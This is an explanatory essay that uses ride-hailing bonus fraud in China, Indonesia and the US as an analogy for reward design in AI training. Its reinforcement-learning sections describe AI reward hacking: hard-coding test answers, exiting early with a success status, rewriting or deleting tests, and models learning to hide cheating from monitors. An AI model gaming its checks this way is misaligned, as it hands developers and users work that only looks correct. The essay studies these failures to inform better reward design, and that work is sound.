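# What ride-hailing fraud teaches about designing rewards for learning agents

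## How platforms pay drivers and riders, and what gaming a reward means

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft take requests for car rides through a phone app and offer them to nearby drivers. The company sets the fare and keeps a share. Drivers mostly choose their own hours, so the company cannot order them to a crowded district on a Friday night and instead pays them to go there. Since the early 2010s, the platforms have spent heavily on bonuses for drivers and credits for riders, and some drivers and riders have learned to collect them without giving or taking a real ride.

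Developers of AI models seem to have much the same problem. They train a model by rewarding results that a computer can check, and the model sometimes earns the reward without doing the work. The platforms have been trying remedies on people for more than a decade, and the question is which of these would also work on a capable learning agent.

### What the companies pay for

A platform can seldom observe the outcome it wants, so it pays for a proxy, which is something it can measure instead. For instance, a trip logged as completed is a proxy for a passenger reaching their destination.

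Trip-count bonuses show the gap between what a company wants and what it rewards. Uber calls its version Quest, and its *Driver Promotions* gives the example of an extra $100 for 30 trips over three days, or $150 for 45 trips over four. According to Uber's *How and why do drivers earn extra?*, the purpose is to head off an expected shortage of drivers, such as at rush hour, but the company counts trips. Under the scoring in Uber's *How Quest works* (2022), a standard ride earns one point and a shared ride earns one for every pickup. The score doesn't depend on the distance or on whether anybody needed to travel.

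Surge raises fares and driver pay where ride requests exceed available drivers. Uber applies it automatically, zone by zone, and shows drivers a heat map of the busy areas. The company wants to bring more cars there and get some riders to wait. It sets the price mainly from the number of riders requesting rides and the number of available drivers, with some allowance for forecasts. A driver sitting in a parked car with the app off isn't counted as available, and groups of drivers later exploited this by logging off together.

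Cancellation fees compensate a driver who is already on the way when the rider cancels. Uber pays either a standard fee or a sum for the time and distance already driven towards the pickup, whichever is more. If the rider never turns up, the driver may get a fee once a countdown timer in the app reaches zero. The fees are presumably meant to let drivers accept requests without worrying about wasted journeys. Uber can measure acceptance, the phone's position and the time, but not whether the driver ever meant to come. Its British rules partly address this by waiving the fee in some cancellations where the driver made no progress towards the rider, drove away from the pickup, or ran more than five minutes past the first estimated arrival time (Phillips, 2025, *Cancellation and Wait Time Fees for Drivers in the UK*).

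A referral bonus goes to an existing user who recruits a new one. In the Canadian city of Lethbridge, Uber's *Terms & Conditions* (2017) promised $300 for each new driver who signed up with the referrer's code and completed 30 trips within 90 days. Uber wanted new drivers who would stay, but it tied the bonus to what it could verify, which was that an account had no earlier trips and then completed 30. Uber's general referral rules forbid people to request themselves as riders, prearrange trips, or open duplicate accounts, presumably because people had tried these things. The rules also cap most referrers at ten paid offers.

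Platforms also give credits to new riders. The *Revenue Recognition* section of Uber's annual report, filed in February 2026, describes coupon-like discounts for attracting riders or winning them back, and credits for a rider whose friend completes a first transaction. The company hopes to gain a person who will keep riding at full price, but it sees only a new account, and one person with five phone numbers can look like five new customers.

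### Four ways of gaming a reward

Gaming a reward means raising the measured proxy without delivering what the proxy stands for. This includes fraud, but also conduct that breaks no rule. Uber's *Follow the law* lists offences including dummy accounts, falsified trips, false cleaning fees and tampering with a phone's GPS location. To choose a remedy, it helps to sort such conduct by whether it interferes with the event, the data about the event, the choice of which events to produce, or the payment record.

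Staging the event means carrying out the steps of a ride without giving anyone a ride. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection in Ride Hailing* (Hewageegana, Harischandra et al., 2025) describes a driver who works with a fake passenger, either an accomplice or the driver's own second account. The passenger requests a ride, the driver accepts and completes it in the app, and no one goes anywhere. If the request goes to another driver, the pair cancel it. This is collusion, coordinated action by several accounts to gain a reward that none could gain alone. A data engineer at Uber (2016) described a variant in which people tied phones with real driver accounts to a dog and took it for a walk, or put the phones on a train. The phone moved and its GPS trace was accurate, but there was no ride. In China and Indonesia, faking trips for bonuses grew into an organised trade.

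Falsifying the inputs means feeding the platform untrue data. Hewageegana and colleagues report that some Indonesian drivers unlocked their phones' operating systems and installed software that reported a false position, so that they appeared closer to waiting passengers and received more requests. Passengers then waited longer because the car was farther away than the app showed. The same kind of software can fake an entire journey, so drivers often combine false inputs with a staged trip.

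A driver can also exploit the formula while obeying the rules. A Quest counts trips, so a driver who is four short of the target on the last evening does better with four short trips than with one long trip to the airport, even if the airport passenger has been waiting longest. The company then gets less of what it was paying for. This is not fraud, and a fraud detector won't detect it, because the readings are accurate and the passengers are real.

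Someone with access to the accounts can alter the payment record, changing the sum owed without changing any rides or readings. AI researchers call the equivalent "reward tampering", which means changing the record or mechanism that issues the reward instead of the behaviour it measures.

Some ride-hailing fraud does not involve gaming a reward. Hewageegana and colleagues describe drivers in Sri Lanka who meet the passenger, offer a price below the app's, end the trip in the app and continue the ride off the books. These drivers cheat the company of its commission, but they don't inflate a proxy or collect a reward.

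### When cheating pays

Whether a driver gains by cheating depends on four quantities. Let *h* be what honest work pays over some period, after costs, and *g* what cheating pays over the same period if nobody notices. Let *p* be the probability that the platform detects the cheating, and *F* the penalty on top of losing *g*. With probability 1 − *p* the cheat keeps *g*; with probability *p* the cheat ends up with a loss of *F*. The average result is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*, and cheating pays when

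(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* > *h*.

Cheating therefore pays as long as the detection rate *p* is below (*g* − *h*)/(*g* + *F*), so the platform has to reach that rate.

Suppose a driver is offered the $100 bonus for 30 trips. In three days she can manage only 20 real trips, so she misses the bonus and makes $200 after costs, which is *h*. Staging the other ten trips would cost her $20 in commission and fuel and earn her the bonus, so *g* is $280. If the platform catches her, it withholds everything from those three days and suspends her account, which costs her another $120 in lost work. At a detection rate of 10%, cheating brings in 0.9 × 280 − 0.1 × 120 = $240 on average, which is more than the $200 she would make honestly. At 25% it brings in only $180. The break-even detection rate is 80/400, or 20%.

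Now let the company raise the bonus and change nothing else:

| Bonus | Cheating pays, if undetected (*g*) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $280 | 20% |
| $200 | $380 | 36% |
| $400 | $580 | 54% |

A company that quadruples the bonus to win a new city therefore needs to catch well over twice the share of cheats. It could raise the penalty instead, but keeping the needed rate at 20% with a $400 bonus would mean raising it from $120 to $1,320. A driver who can open a new account under another name would avoid most of that penalty.

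This result depends on the honest driver missing the bonus, so the dangerous targets are those just beyond what honest work can reach. If honest work earns the bonus as reliably as cheating does, a bigger bonus adds the same amount to *g* and *h*. The gap between them doesn't change, but the cheat has more to lose, so the detection rate needed falls slightly.

Wrongful accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose the platform wrongly flags 5% of honest drivers and treats them as cheats. Honest work is worth 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 120 = $184 on average, and the detection rate needed at the $100 bonus rises from 20% to 24%. Among other things, the model ignores that drivers do not know *p*, that some would never cheat for any amount of money, and that others cannot afford to risk a suspension even when the odds favor cheating.

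Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible when people earn the most by doing what the designer wants. Jinsong Tan, a machine-learning specialist on Uber's fraud team, used the term in 2016 to describe the company's goal of a platform on which "it simply does not make economic sense for frauds to operate". He said that changes to the dispatch algorithm, which assigns requests to drivers, had moved the system in that direction. Such changes affect *g* and *h*, whereas detection and punishment affect *p* and *F*.

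A penalty of the right size can also make a rule incentive compatible. In the theoretical model in *Ridesharing with Driver Location Preferences* (2019), drivers report which of two districts they prefer, and the platform pays them more for working in the other one. A driver can lie about her preference, collect the higher rate in the district she likes, and decline to work whenever the platform sends her elsewhere. To prevent this, the platform charges drivers for declining, just enough to cancel the gain from the lie. The paper proves that this lie is the most profitable untruthful strategy, so the same charge also removes the gain from any other. Real platforms rarely have such a proof. *Driver Surge Pricing*, the theoretical work behind Uber's later redesign of its surge formula, shows that the company's standard method for years, multiplying fares during a surge, is not incentive compatible.

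### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which developers take a real bug from a public software project and reward the model if its fix passes a set of hidden tests, used as a proxy for whether the fix is correct.

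Suppose the task is to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check 1900, 2023 and 2024. A function that applies the calendar rule passes all three tests, but so does one that returns "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year, which is wrong about 2028. A model that has seen or guessed the tests can earn full reward with either function, and training reinforces the shortcut just as it would the real solution. When an AI model games a reward like this, in training or in a test, researchers call it reward hacking.

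Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the gap between the true objective *r\**, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy reward *r̃* as Δ = *r\** − *r̃*. Reward hacking occurs when training moves a model towards outputs that score high on *r̃* while *r\** gets worse. They trace this to compression, in which a scoring rule reduces a complicated aim to one number and very different behaviours get the same score, just as a real trip and a well-staged one look the same in a trip log. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high score tends to mean good work, and this connection fails only under stronger optimisation pressure.

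The four ways of gaming carry over fairly well. The leap-year lookup resembles a staged trip, since the tests really do pass but the ability they should demonstrate is absent. Among the known hacks that Gui lists, exiting early with a success status is a false input, and deleting or rewriting the tests is reward tampering. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a thought experiment from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot's reward depends on seeing no mess. The robot might close its cameras, which falsifies the input, or make messes to clean up, which stages the event. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a real case of exploiting the formula. A scoring model at OpenAI gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar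 creatures, and the models in training learned to mention them, which broke no rule.

Misunderstanding the task does not explain all such behaviour. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests advanced models, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code but, when asked, showed that they knew users did not want this.

The deterrence condition also has a counterpart in training. Suppose a passed test scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, with no further penalty. If honest attempts at a hard task succeed 10% of the time, then *h* is 0.1. A hack that always works unless it is caught has *g* equal to 1, so the grader must catch more than 90% of hacks for honest attempts to earn more on average. On an easy task, where honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, it needs to catch only more than 5%. This fits Gui's finding that attempts to cheat were rare on easy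 problems and concentrated on the hardest, though he attributes the behaviour to shortcuts the models had learned in leaky training environments.

The arithmetic does not show that drivers and models respond alike. A suspended driver loses income and may decide to stop cheating. A penalty in training changes the model itself, and if the penalty applies only to cheating that a monitor catches, the model may learn either to cheat less or to hide its cheating better. The comparison between drivers and AI agents is therefore a hypothesis that needs to be tested separately for each remedy.

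## Fake trips for bonuses in China and Indonesia, 2015–2019

In mid-2015 Uber had about 11% of ride bookings in China, while Didi Kuaidi, a local rival later renamed Didi Chuxing, had 78%. To catch up, Uber pledged to spend $1 billion there that year and paid drivers bonuses of up to three times the fare. Macau Daily Times' *One driver explains how he’s helping rip off Uber* (2015), a Bloomberg story, describes a Shanghai security guard, under the alias James Li, who earned 3,000 yuan a month at his full-time job. In one month he made another 8,000 yuan driving for Uber at weekends, part of it with no passenger in the car.

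Many of the bonuses depended on the number of trips. According to Quartz's *Fake drivers and passengers are boosting Uber’s growth in China*, Uber was reportedly paying 300 yuan (about $50) for every 30 trips and 400 yuan for every 40. China Internet Watch describes a more generous offer from April 2015, under which a driver who took 70 orders in a week would earn at least 7,000 yuan.

### Nurses, patients and injections

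Drivers described the trade in medical terms. A driver who wanted a fake trip was a "patient", the hired booker was a "nurse", and the fake ride request was an "injection". The driver asked for an injection on an invitation-only online forum. The nurse then used special software to request a ride from a spot next to the driver, because Uber sent requests to nearby cars. The driver accepted and drove the route empty while the nurse followed the journey remotely, confirmed it and paid Uber. Afterwards the driver repaid the nurse the fare plus a fee of about $1.60, and kept the fare and bonus that Uber paid him.

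An injection was most useful when the driver had to go somewhere anyway. Li might book a fake trip to the airport, knowing that a real passenger was waiting there. A former Didi driver named Zhang told Motherboard that he began taking fake trips after driving the length of Beijing without a booking. His nurse would book a route that suited him, and he would drive 17 or 18 kilometres in an empty car. Fake trips paid the most during rush hours because bonuses were highest then.

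A driver with a modified phone that ran several accounts could also play the passenger himself instead of using a nurse. China Internet Watch estimates that this made up about half of the trade. In some crews, four people sat in one car, each with many accounts, and took turns as the passenger on short trips. Other sellers didn't need a car because their software faked the passenger, the route and the driver's position. Uber recorded completed trips whether a crew staged them or software falsified the inputs.

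The riders' side of the trade depended on the free-ride vouchers that came with new accounts. China Daily's *Phantom rides leave Uber drivers in a quandary* (2015) found more than 300 shops on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, selling modified phones and passenger accounts. An account cost 15 yuan, and one salesman said his shop had sold more than 15,000 within a month. A medium-sized team of nurses might hold over 30,000 unused accounts. Nurses could not exchange a voucher for cash, but they could use it on a fake ride and split the proceeds with the driver. Zhang paid his nurse 20 yuan for redeeming a 50-yuan voucher, in effect buying it at 40% of face value.

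Huang (2016) reported on a Beijing taxi driver's wife who began by collecting Didi coupons for herself. Didi allowed one coupon per phone number, so she kept changing numbers on the same phone until the company blocked her. She found someone to unblock the account and learned to turn coupons into cash. Between February and June 2015, she requested rides from passenger accounts she had bought and accepted them through the driver accounts of five people, including her husband and brother. This earned her a little over 14,000 yuan in coupons. Didi noticed a cluster of orders whose fares equaled or slightly exceeded the coupon, from drivers who accepted orders unusually often. The passenger accounts shared an IP address and a phone serial number. A court sentenced her to eight months in prison and fined her 4,000 yuan.

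### One fake trip in yuan

Wang Xiangyu had only just started driving for Uber when, according to China Daily, a booker offered him an injection. She would pay him 50 yuan, the value of a new passenger's coupon, and he would give her 25 yuan as commission. The newspaper also reports that Uber cut its bonus for each trip from 50 yuan to 30. If that bonus came on top of the coupon, and leaving aside fuel and Uber's own share of the fare, one fake trip works out like this:

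| | With a 50-yuan bonus | With a 30-yuan bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Uber covers the fare through the coupon | 50 | 50 |
| Uber pays the driver's bonus | 50 | 30 |
| The driver pays the nurse | 25 | 25 |
| **The driver keeps** | **75** | **55** |
| **Uber loses** | **100** | **80** |

If the nurse buys a fresh account for each trip, she keeps 10 of her 25 yuan. A modified phone that generated its own accounts cost 2,000 yuan, so at a saving of 15 yuan per trip it would pay for itself after 134 trips. Wang did better than the table suggests, because he was carrying a real Didi passenger at the same time, and Didi paid a subsidy of twice the fare for that trip. The fake trip used no extra fuel, and his phone really was moving through the city.

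Uber paid 80 or 100 yuan for each fake trip, which had no real customer and created a false record of demand. China Daily estimated that 30,000 fake trips a day could cost the company more than 2.7 million yuan. That comes to 90 yuan per trip, close to the totals in the table and three times the reduced bonus alone.

All the money the driver and the nurse share on a trip like this comes from the platform, so faking stops being profitable once the platform gives out no more than it takes in. The cut from 50 to 30 yuan was far too small to reach that point, because the coupon would leave each of them 25 yuan even with no driver bonus. Without a coupon, the driver has to repay the whole fare, and he profits only if the bonus exceeds the nurse's fee plus Uber's share of the fare.

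### How common the fakes were

Estimates for China differed by a factor of ten or more:

| Who gave the figure | When | Share of Uber's bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, in Macau Daily Times | June 2015 | under 10% |
| Press reports, cited in China Daily | July 2015 | 30–40% |
| Uber, in China Daily | July 2015 | about 3% |

Uber claimed about a million bookings a day, so this is the difference between 30,000 fake trips a day and 300,000 or more. Uber's two figures, 3% and under 10%, are compatible. But Uber took the 3% from its own detection system, so it counted any fake trip the system missed as real.

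Only Uber had the trip records. Reporters could establish that the trade existed by interviewing drivers, browsing the shops and reading the forums, but they couldn't tell how large it was relative to real rides. Bloomberg's reporters concluded that there were no reliable estimates. The market in accounts shows only that the high estimate of 300,000 fake trips a day is possible. Sellers advised using each account fewer than ten times, so that many trips would use up at least 30,000 accounts a day, or 900,000 a month. Sixty shops could have supplied them if each sold as many as the one whose salesman claimed 15,000 sales a month, and there were more than 300 shops. But nobody knows what the other shops sold, and the salesman may have exaggerated.

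Uber also had a reason to prefer a low estimate of fake trips. It was raising money for its Chinese business and had just told investors about its million daily trips, a figure that Zhang Xu, an analyst at Analysys International, called "definitely exaggerated". Investors used trip counts as a proxy for growth, much as Uber used them as a proxy for useful driving, and fake trips inflated both measures. Beijing prosecutors said that some companies, which they did not name, knowingly tolerated fake orders because the inflated figures helped them raise funds. There is no proof that Uber did. It was paying heavily for each fake trip and said it was working to reduce their share to below 0.5% within two months.

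### How Uber responded

In the summer of 2015, Uber replaced the income it guaranteed drivers who met a weekly quota with doubled fares. It had already raised the quota from 70 orders to 85 and lowered the guarantee from 7,000 yuan to 6,000, or from 100 yuan per order to about 71. Under the new rule, a large number of small fake trips no longer earned a large bonus. If a driver faked 85 trips at 10 yuan each, the guarantee would top up his 850 yuan to 6,000, a subsidy of 5,150 yuan. Doubled fares would pay him an extra 850.

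At the same time, Uber stopped sending each request to the nearest car and began choosing at random among cars in a small area. A scammer placing a fake request could no longer be sure it would reach the driver who had paid for it. If it went to another driver, the scammer had to cancel, and too many cancellations could get the account frozen.

The new dispatch rule hurt honest drivers, who complained of receiving more stray fake orders. Liu Quanfeng, a driver interviewed by China Daily, had received 31 bookings in a week but picked up only 11 passengers. Uber withheld subsidies from drivers whose cancellation rate exceeded 55%, so fake orders could cost an honest driver his bonus.

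Experienced cheats also adapted. They advised faking trips in deserted places, where no other car was close enough to receive the request, and worked out which fares would earn the most under the new formula. Mr. Lin, a frequent cheat, told reporters that he now faked the trips himself because hiring a nurse was no longer worth the money.

By 2016 Didi was also basing dispatch less on distance and more on drivers' ratings, which made it harder for a nurse to reach a particular driver by placing a request near him. Motherboard pointed out that ratings could be abused too. An Uber driver described a passenger who got into the car and immediately started bargaining for a lower fare in return for a top rating.

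Uber said it permanently banned every driver or passenger it caught. Li knew of dozens of drivers who had lost their accounts within a month, and he was starting to think the risk was too high. But Quartz found access to driver accounts on sale for as little as seven yuan, so a banned driver could return under another name. Uber and Taobao closed shops that sold modified phones, but many of the large sellers came back under other names or moved to the messaging service WeChat.

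Uber needed to recognise phones as well as accounts to make its bans last. Some Chinese drivers were buying stolen phones, opening dummy accounts on them and using them to request rides. According to Techdirt's *That Story About Uber Tracking People After They Deleted The App?* (2017), Uber's iPhone app read identifiers such as the device's serial number, so Uber could recognise a phone even after somebody had deleted the app, erased the phone and reinstalled the app. This broke Apple's privacy rules, and Uber tried to hide it from people at Apple's headquarters by drawing a virtual boundary around the site.

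Apple found out anyway, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, confronted Uber's, Travis Kalanick, in early 2015, according to Engadget's *Apple threatened to drop Uber's app over iPhone tagging* (2017). Cook demanded that Uber stop if it wanted to stay in the App Store. *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App* (Lui, 2017) reports that Kalanick agreed. When the story came out two years later, many headlines accused Uber of following people who had deleted the app. Uber denied this, and Techdirt argued that recognising a phone on reinstallation is different from tracking its owner. Still, the privacy complaint had some substance, because Uber had deceived Apple and collected an identifier that the rules prohibited it from collecting.

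Uber kept using device identification, and by the summer of 2015 it was freezing phones by their IMEI, the 15-digit number that identifies a handset, so that no account would work on a frozen phone. Sellers responded with phones whose IMEI the user could change, for 2,000 to 2,500 yuan. These cost far more than a 15-yuan account, but a driver could change the phone's identity repeatedly.

A lawyer told China Internet Watch that faking orders was a breach of contract and would not easily count as a crime, and that companies seldom found it worth suing. Didi nevertheless went to the police in Beijing and Shanghai in April and August 2015. Shen (2016), in *恶意刷单套取补贴 专车司机因犯诈骗罪被判刑*, reported that courts convicted several Didi drivers of fraud and sentenced them to between eight months and a year in prison.

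The subsidy contest ended in August 2016, when Uber agreed to merge its Chinese business into Didi. In *Uber China Merges with Didi Chuxing*, Kalanick (2016) justified the merger by saying that both companies were investing billions of dollars in China and neither had made a profit there. He did not mention fraud. Cendrowski (2016) put Didi's subsidies at more than $1 billion a year. With the rivalry over, the combined company could spend less. Within weeks, Cendrowski (2016), in *Didi's China Users Can't Stop Complaining About Higher Prices*, reported higher fares and expected cuts in driver bonuses.

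### Ghost drivers

In September 2016, as bonuses fell, a different fraud appeared on Uber's Chinese app. Passengers saw drivers whose profile photos looked like corpses. Sixth Tone's *‘Ghost Drivers’ Plague Uber China* explains how these "ghost drivers" got paid. A frightened passenger would cancel and owe a cancellation fee. If the passenger didn't cancel, the driver reported a pickup, ended the trip at once, and collected a small fare.

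The small sums help explain why the scheme could work. A 24-year-old in Zhengzhou lost 4.20 yuan ($0.60) and didn't bother to report it. Customers interviewed for Forbes' *Ghost Drivers Are Just One Of Uber China's Problems Following Didi Takeover* typically paid around 10 yuan. The head of one consultancy said there were thousands of cases a day nationwide, while Didi called them "rather sporadic". Uber banned the reported accounts and refunded passengers who complained.

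The photos may also have been meant to get around Uber's facial recognition, which was designed to match drivers with the pictures it had on file. Uber had introduced it partly because of fraud in China, according to *Uber ‘Ghost Drivers’ in China Are Scamming and Scaring Customers* (Farber, 2016). An Uber employee cited by the South China Morning Post said the altered faces were partly for this purpose and suspected an organised gang.

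The money in this fraud came from passengers rather than subsidies, so smaller bonuses left the loophole as profitable as before. An analyst at the research firm Forrester blamed weaker enforcement, since many of Uber's anti-fraud staff, including the head of the team, were leaving after the merger. The timing fits her explanation, but it would also fit if drivers were looking for another source of money after losing their bonuses.

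### Fictitious orders in Indonesia

In Indonesia the main rivals were Go-Jek, a local company, and Grab, from Singapore. Go-Jek paid its motorcycle drivers a bonus of up to 200,000 rupiah ($14) a day if they completed at least 60% of their bookings. Grab required a cancellation rate below 10%. Drivers called a fake order an "opik" and an app that faked their location a "tuyul", after a childlike spirit in folklore that steals for its master.

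The methods in Indonesia resembled those in China. According to South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?*, computer stalls in Jakarta's malls sold fake accounts for up to a million rupiah, and drivers used them to book their own rides. Some also installed unofficial versions of the companies' apps, which hid the false location and let them cancel orders without hurting their record. Honest drivers received stray orders here too. One Go-Jek driver who delivered parcels by scooter was asked to deliver a locomotive, and cancelling the order counted against his bonus.

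Police cases show how much money organised groups could make by using many accounts. In Central Java, eight drivers with 53 fake driver accounts and 213 phones took at least 6 billion rupiah ($418,000) from Grab. Twelve others in Jakarta cost the company 600 million rupiah over at least three months. *Ride-hailing app drivers caught faking orders, earning Rp 10 million per day* (The Jakarta Post, February 2019) describes suspects who had registered up to 30 fake accounts each. Their reported earnings of 10 million rupiah a day were fifty times the maximum bonus Go-Jek had offered a motorcycle driver the year before.

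Grab's campaign against fictitious orders, launched in January, combined automated detection with police raids and rewards for informers (Grab, 2018). In August it added a feature that blocked any driver with a false-location app on their phone. According to Akbar's *Grab Indonesia Launches `Anti Tuyul` Feature*, drivers could get back into their accounts by deleting the app. This mild penalty let drivers who had used the app for a minor purpose stop without losing their livelihoods.

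Grab also closed accounts on a large scale. Coconuts' *Grab fires tens of thousands of drivers in Indonesia over fraudulent activities* reports that most closures followed a warning, but that serious cases led to immediate removal. The headline probably overstates the number of people, because Grab's managing director spoke of tens of thousands of "fictitious accounts", and one person could hold thirty. Go-Jek said that by June 2018 it had sanctioned hundreds of thousands of drivers and customers. It believed that outsiders were deliberately bringing fake orders to its platform, because over 80% of the fake orders were concentrated in particular areas and hours.

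Indonesian surveys were no more conclusive than the Chinese estimates. The Institute for Development of Economics and Finance (INDEF), a research institute in Jakarta, found that 61% of drivers knew another driver who had cheated. More than 80% received fake orders every week, and a third received them every day. These figures do not measure the share of trips that were fake. Hundreds of drivers may know the same cheat. A driver who gets one fake order out of 80 in a week also counts toward the 80%, although only about 1% of his orders are fake.

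A smaller study by the consultancy Spire estimated that almost 30% of Go-Jek's orders and 5% of Grab's were fraudulent. Yap reports that the study relied on 40 drivers and 280 users. Go-Jek objected that such a sample could not represent its drivers or its volume of orders. That seems right, and Spire's approach was mainly qualitative. Grab said it was working to reduce its rate to below 1%.

Grab's most widely repeated number has been misreported. Grab (2018) announced in June, citing its own market research, that up to 20% of rides in Indonesia "could be impacted by fraud if left unchecked". The South China Morning Post reported that up to 20% of all rides in Southeast Asia were fake, but Grab had described only what might happen in Indonesia without countermeasures.

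### The drivers' side

Some drivers cheated because the bonus had become too hard to earn honestly. Two of the Chinese drivers in China Internet Watch's account, Mr. Li and Mr. Wang, faked trips only occasionally and blamed the rising quota. To reach 85 orders in a week, they had to work 12 hours a day for six days, carrying about 15 passengers each day. Other drivers resented the cheats, who earned more for less work. These drivers preferred the new rule, which still let them make up to 5,000 yuan a week with real passengers.

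Zhang, the former Didi driver, eventually quit. He said drivers received only 70% of the fare and Didi's bonuses were no longer generous. The Conversation reported that drivers in Indonesia had about ten seconds to accept or reject an order. A survey of 300 drivers there in late 2018 found that 72.3% were earning less than when they started (Tempo's *Online Taxi Drivers` Income Drops 50 Percent according to Survey* (2018)).

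Many Indonesian drivers also used false-location apps, or tuyul, to get real orders. Vice's *Delivery Drivers Are Using Grey Market Apps*, based on an MIT researcher's interviews, describes a McDonald's on a busy Jakarta road where about a dozen Go-Jek drivers waited for food orders. The system favoured the closest drivers, so some crowded towards the middle of the car park. Others sat under nearby shelters and used a tuyul to put their location pin in the middle. When an order came, they collected the food and delivered it.

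These drivers falsified an input, but the customer got the delivery and the company got the work it had paid for. The deception harmed other drivers in the queue, who had gone to the right place, and customers who waited somewhat longer. The drivers who cheated had a reasonable complaint about Go-Jek's use of distance as a proxy for deciding who should get an order, because they often had nowhere to wait nearby. Malls and car parks turned them away, and their queues outside railway stations could block the road.

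Go-Jek threatened to permanently suspend anyone it caught using a tuyul, even if their deliveries were real. A founder of a drivers' group proposed a compromise that would let drivers place the pin anywhere within a kilometre of their true position. This would add a minute or two to a motorcycle pickup, and the limit would prevent drivers from inventing trips across the city. Go-Jek did adopt some ideas from the unofficial apps. Drivers had built a tool that accepted orders automatically, and the company later added this function to its own app. It also briefly let drivers filter orders, but according to drivers it withdrew the option when too many of them selected only certain kinds.

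### Whether detection or smaller subsidies reduced the fraud

None of the companies published fake-trip rates over time alongside the bonuses it was paying, so it is hard to separate the effect of new bonus and dispatch rules from the effect of stricter enforcement. In China, Uber changed the bonus formula and the dispatch rule in the same week and tightened its account freezes at about the same time. The drivers' accounts support both explanations. Lin said the new rules had made hiring a nurse unprofitable. James Li said "safe shots" were getting harder to find because detection had improved.

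The better evidence for the role of subsidies comes from drivers who could choose between platforms. According to China Internet Watch, they preferred to fake trips on Uber because it paid the most, and turned to Didi only when its subsidies were higher or during rush hour. Didi said it had "almost no false bookings" partly because its incentives were lower, but it also credited its detection system and had an interest in looking better than Uber. Subsidies were also falling for ordinary commercial reasons. In June 2015 Kalanick told Caixin, in *Uber CEO Enjoying a Fast China Ride*, that they were going down in many Chinese cities, and compared them to the coupons a new grocery store hands out until it is busy.

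The most impressive figure for detection is Grab's claim that it had reduced fraud by 80% since 2017. Grab did not explain how it measured this, and a count of detected fakes also falls when cheats get better at hiding. Drivers' incomes were dropping over the same period, which may partly reflect smaller bonuses. The driver with the locomotive order provided some independent support when he said he was receiving fewer fakes than before, but he drove for Go-Jek. The 2019 arrests in Jakarta also came after all of Grab's measures were in place.

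Smaller subsidies are probably the better defense against staged trips, because without a subsidy the participants only pass their own money through the platform and lose the commission. They do much less against other kinds of fraud. Long after the subsidy war, Sixth Tone's *Fare Play* (2025) described Chinese drivers who used software to add 30 to 80 yuan to a passenger's fare or to appear in an airport queue without being there. Shanghai police had taken action against 60 suspects, and Didi had blocked more than 200 cheating tools in 2023. The fraud had moved to passengers' payments and the allocation of good trips, where the platform still depended on detection.

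Developers of AI models cannot copy the most reliable part of this remedy. A model has no expenses when it attempts a task, so every reward is in effect a subsidy, and a model would learn nothing from a reward of zero. Shrinking all rewards equally would not help either, since a successful hack would still score higher than an honest failure. Uber's switch from a weekly guarantee to doubled fares is more applicable. The guarantee paid drivers a large sum for reaching a threshold, much like rewarding a model only when it passes a test, while doubled fares made the payment depend more on the size of each trip. A developer could similarly give partial credit for partial work, which would narrow the difference in reward between an honest attempt and a hack, provided that the partial work is harder to fake than the final result.

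## Drivers who logged off together, and the redesign of surge pay

Faking trips is profitable only while a platform subsidises them. Surge pricing let drivers raise their pay while carrying real passengers, and they exploited it in two unrelated ways. Groups of drivers switched off their apps at the same moment, so the software registered a shortage and raised the price. Other drivers, acting alone, took the trips that surge overpaid and refused the rest. Some also collected surge pay by using apps that faked their location, but giving the platform false data would work under almost any pay formula. Uber's later redesign of surge pay gave drivers less reason to refuse trips, but they could still gain by logging off together.

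### Evidence of joint log-offs

In August 2017 the University of Warwick announced a study by Mareike Möhlmann and Ola Henfridsson of its business school and Lior Zalmanson of New York University. The researchers had interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on the drivers' forum UberPeople.net. One driver on the forum told the others to "stay logged off until surge". Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week. The researchers also found drivers who accepted one passenger on UberPOOL, the shared-ride service, and then logged off to avoid detours for other passengers.

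The researchers saw this as a reaction to management by software. Drivers did not know how Uber calculated their bonus targets or assigned rides, and they believed the app stopped sending them rides when they came close to a bonus. *Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017), the conference paper from the project, sorts the drivers' responses into guessing, resisting, switching to other apps, and gaming the system.

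As in China, interviews and forum posts could not show how common the practice was. They also did not show whether the price rose or how much anyone earned. Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, called some of the forum material "anecdata". *Your Private Driver*, a blog column written from a driver's point of view, said that drivers had long talked about such schemes but had never got enough people to join. According to IBTimes' *Uber conspiracy*, Uber replied that many of the comments were untrue, that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible", and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

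Better evidence came in May 2019 from Reagan National Airport, near Washington. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a local television report, describes a parking lot where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night they turned off their apps for a minute or two, waited for the price to climb, and turned them back on. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes a driver who said they all knew when the planes landed and turned off their apps five minutes before. "They surge $10, $12, sometimes $19," he said.

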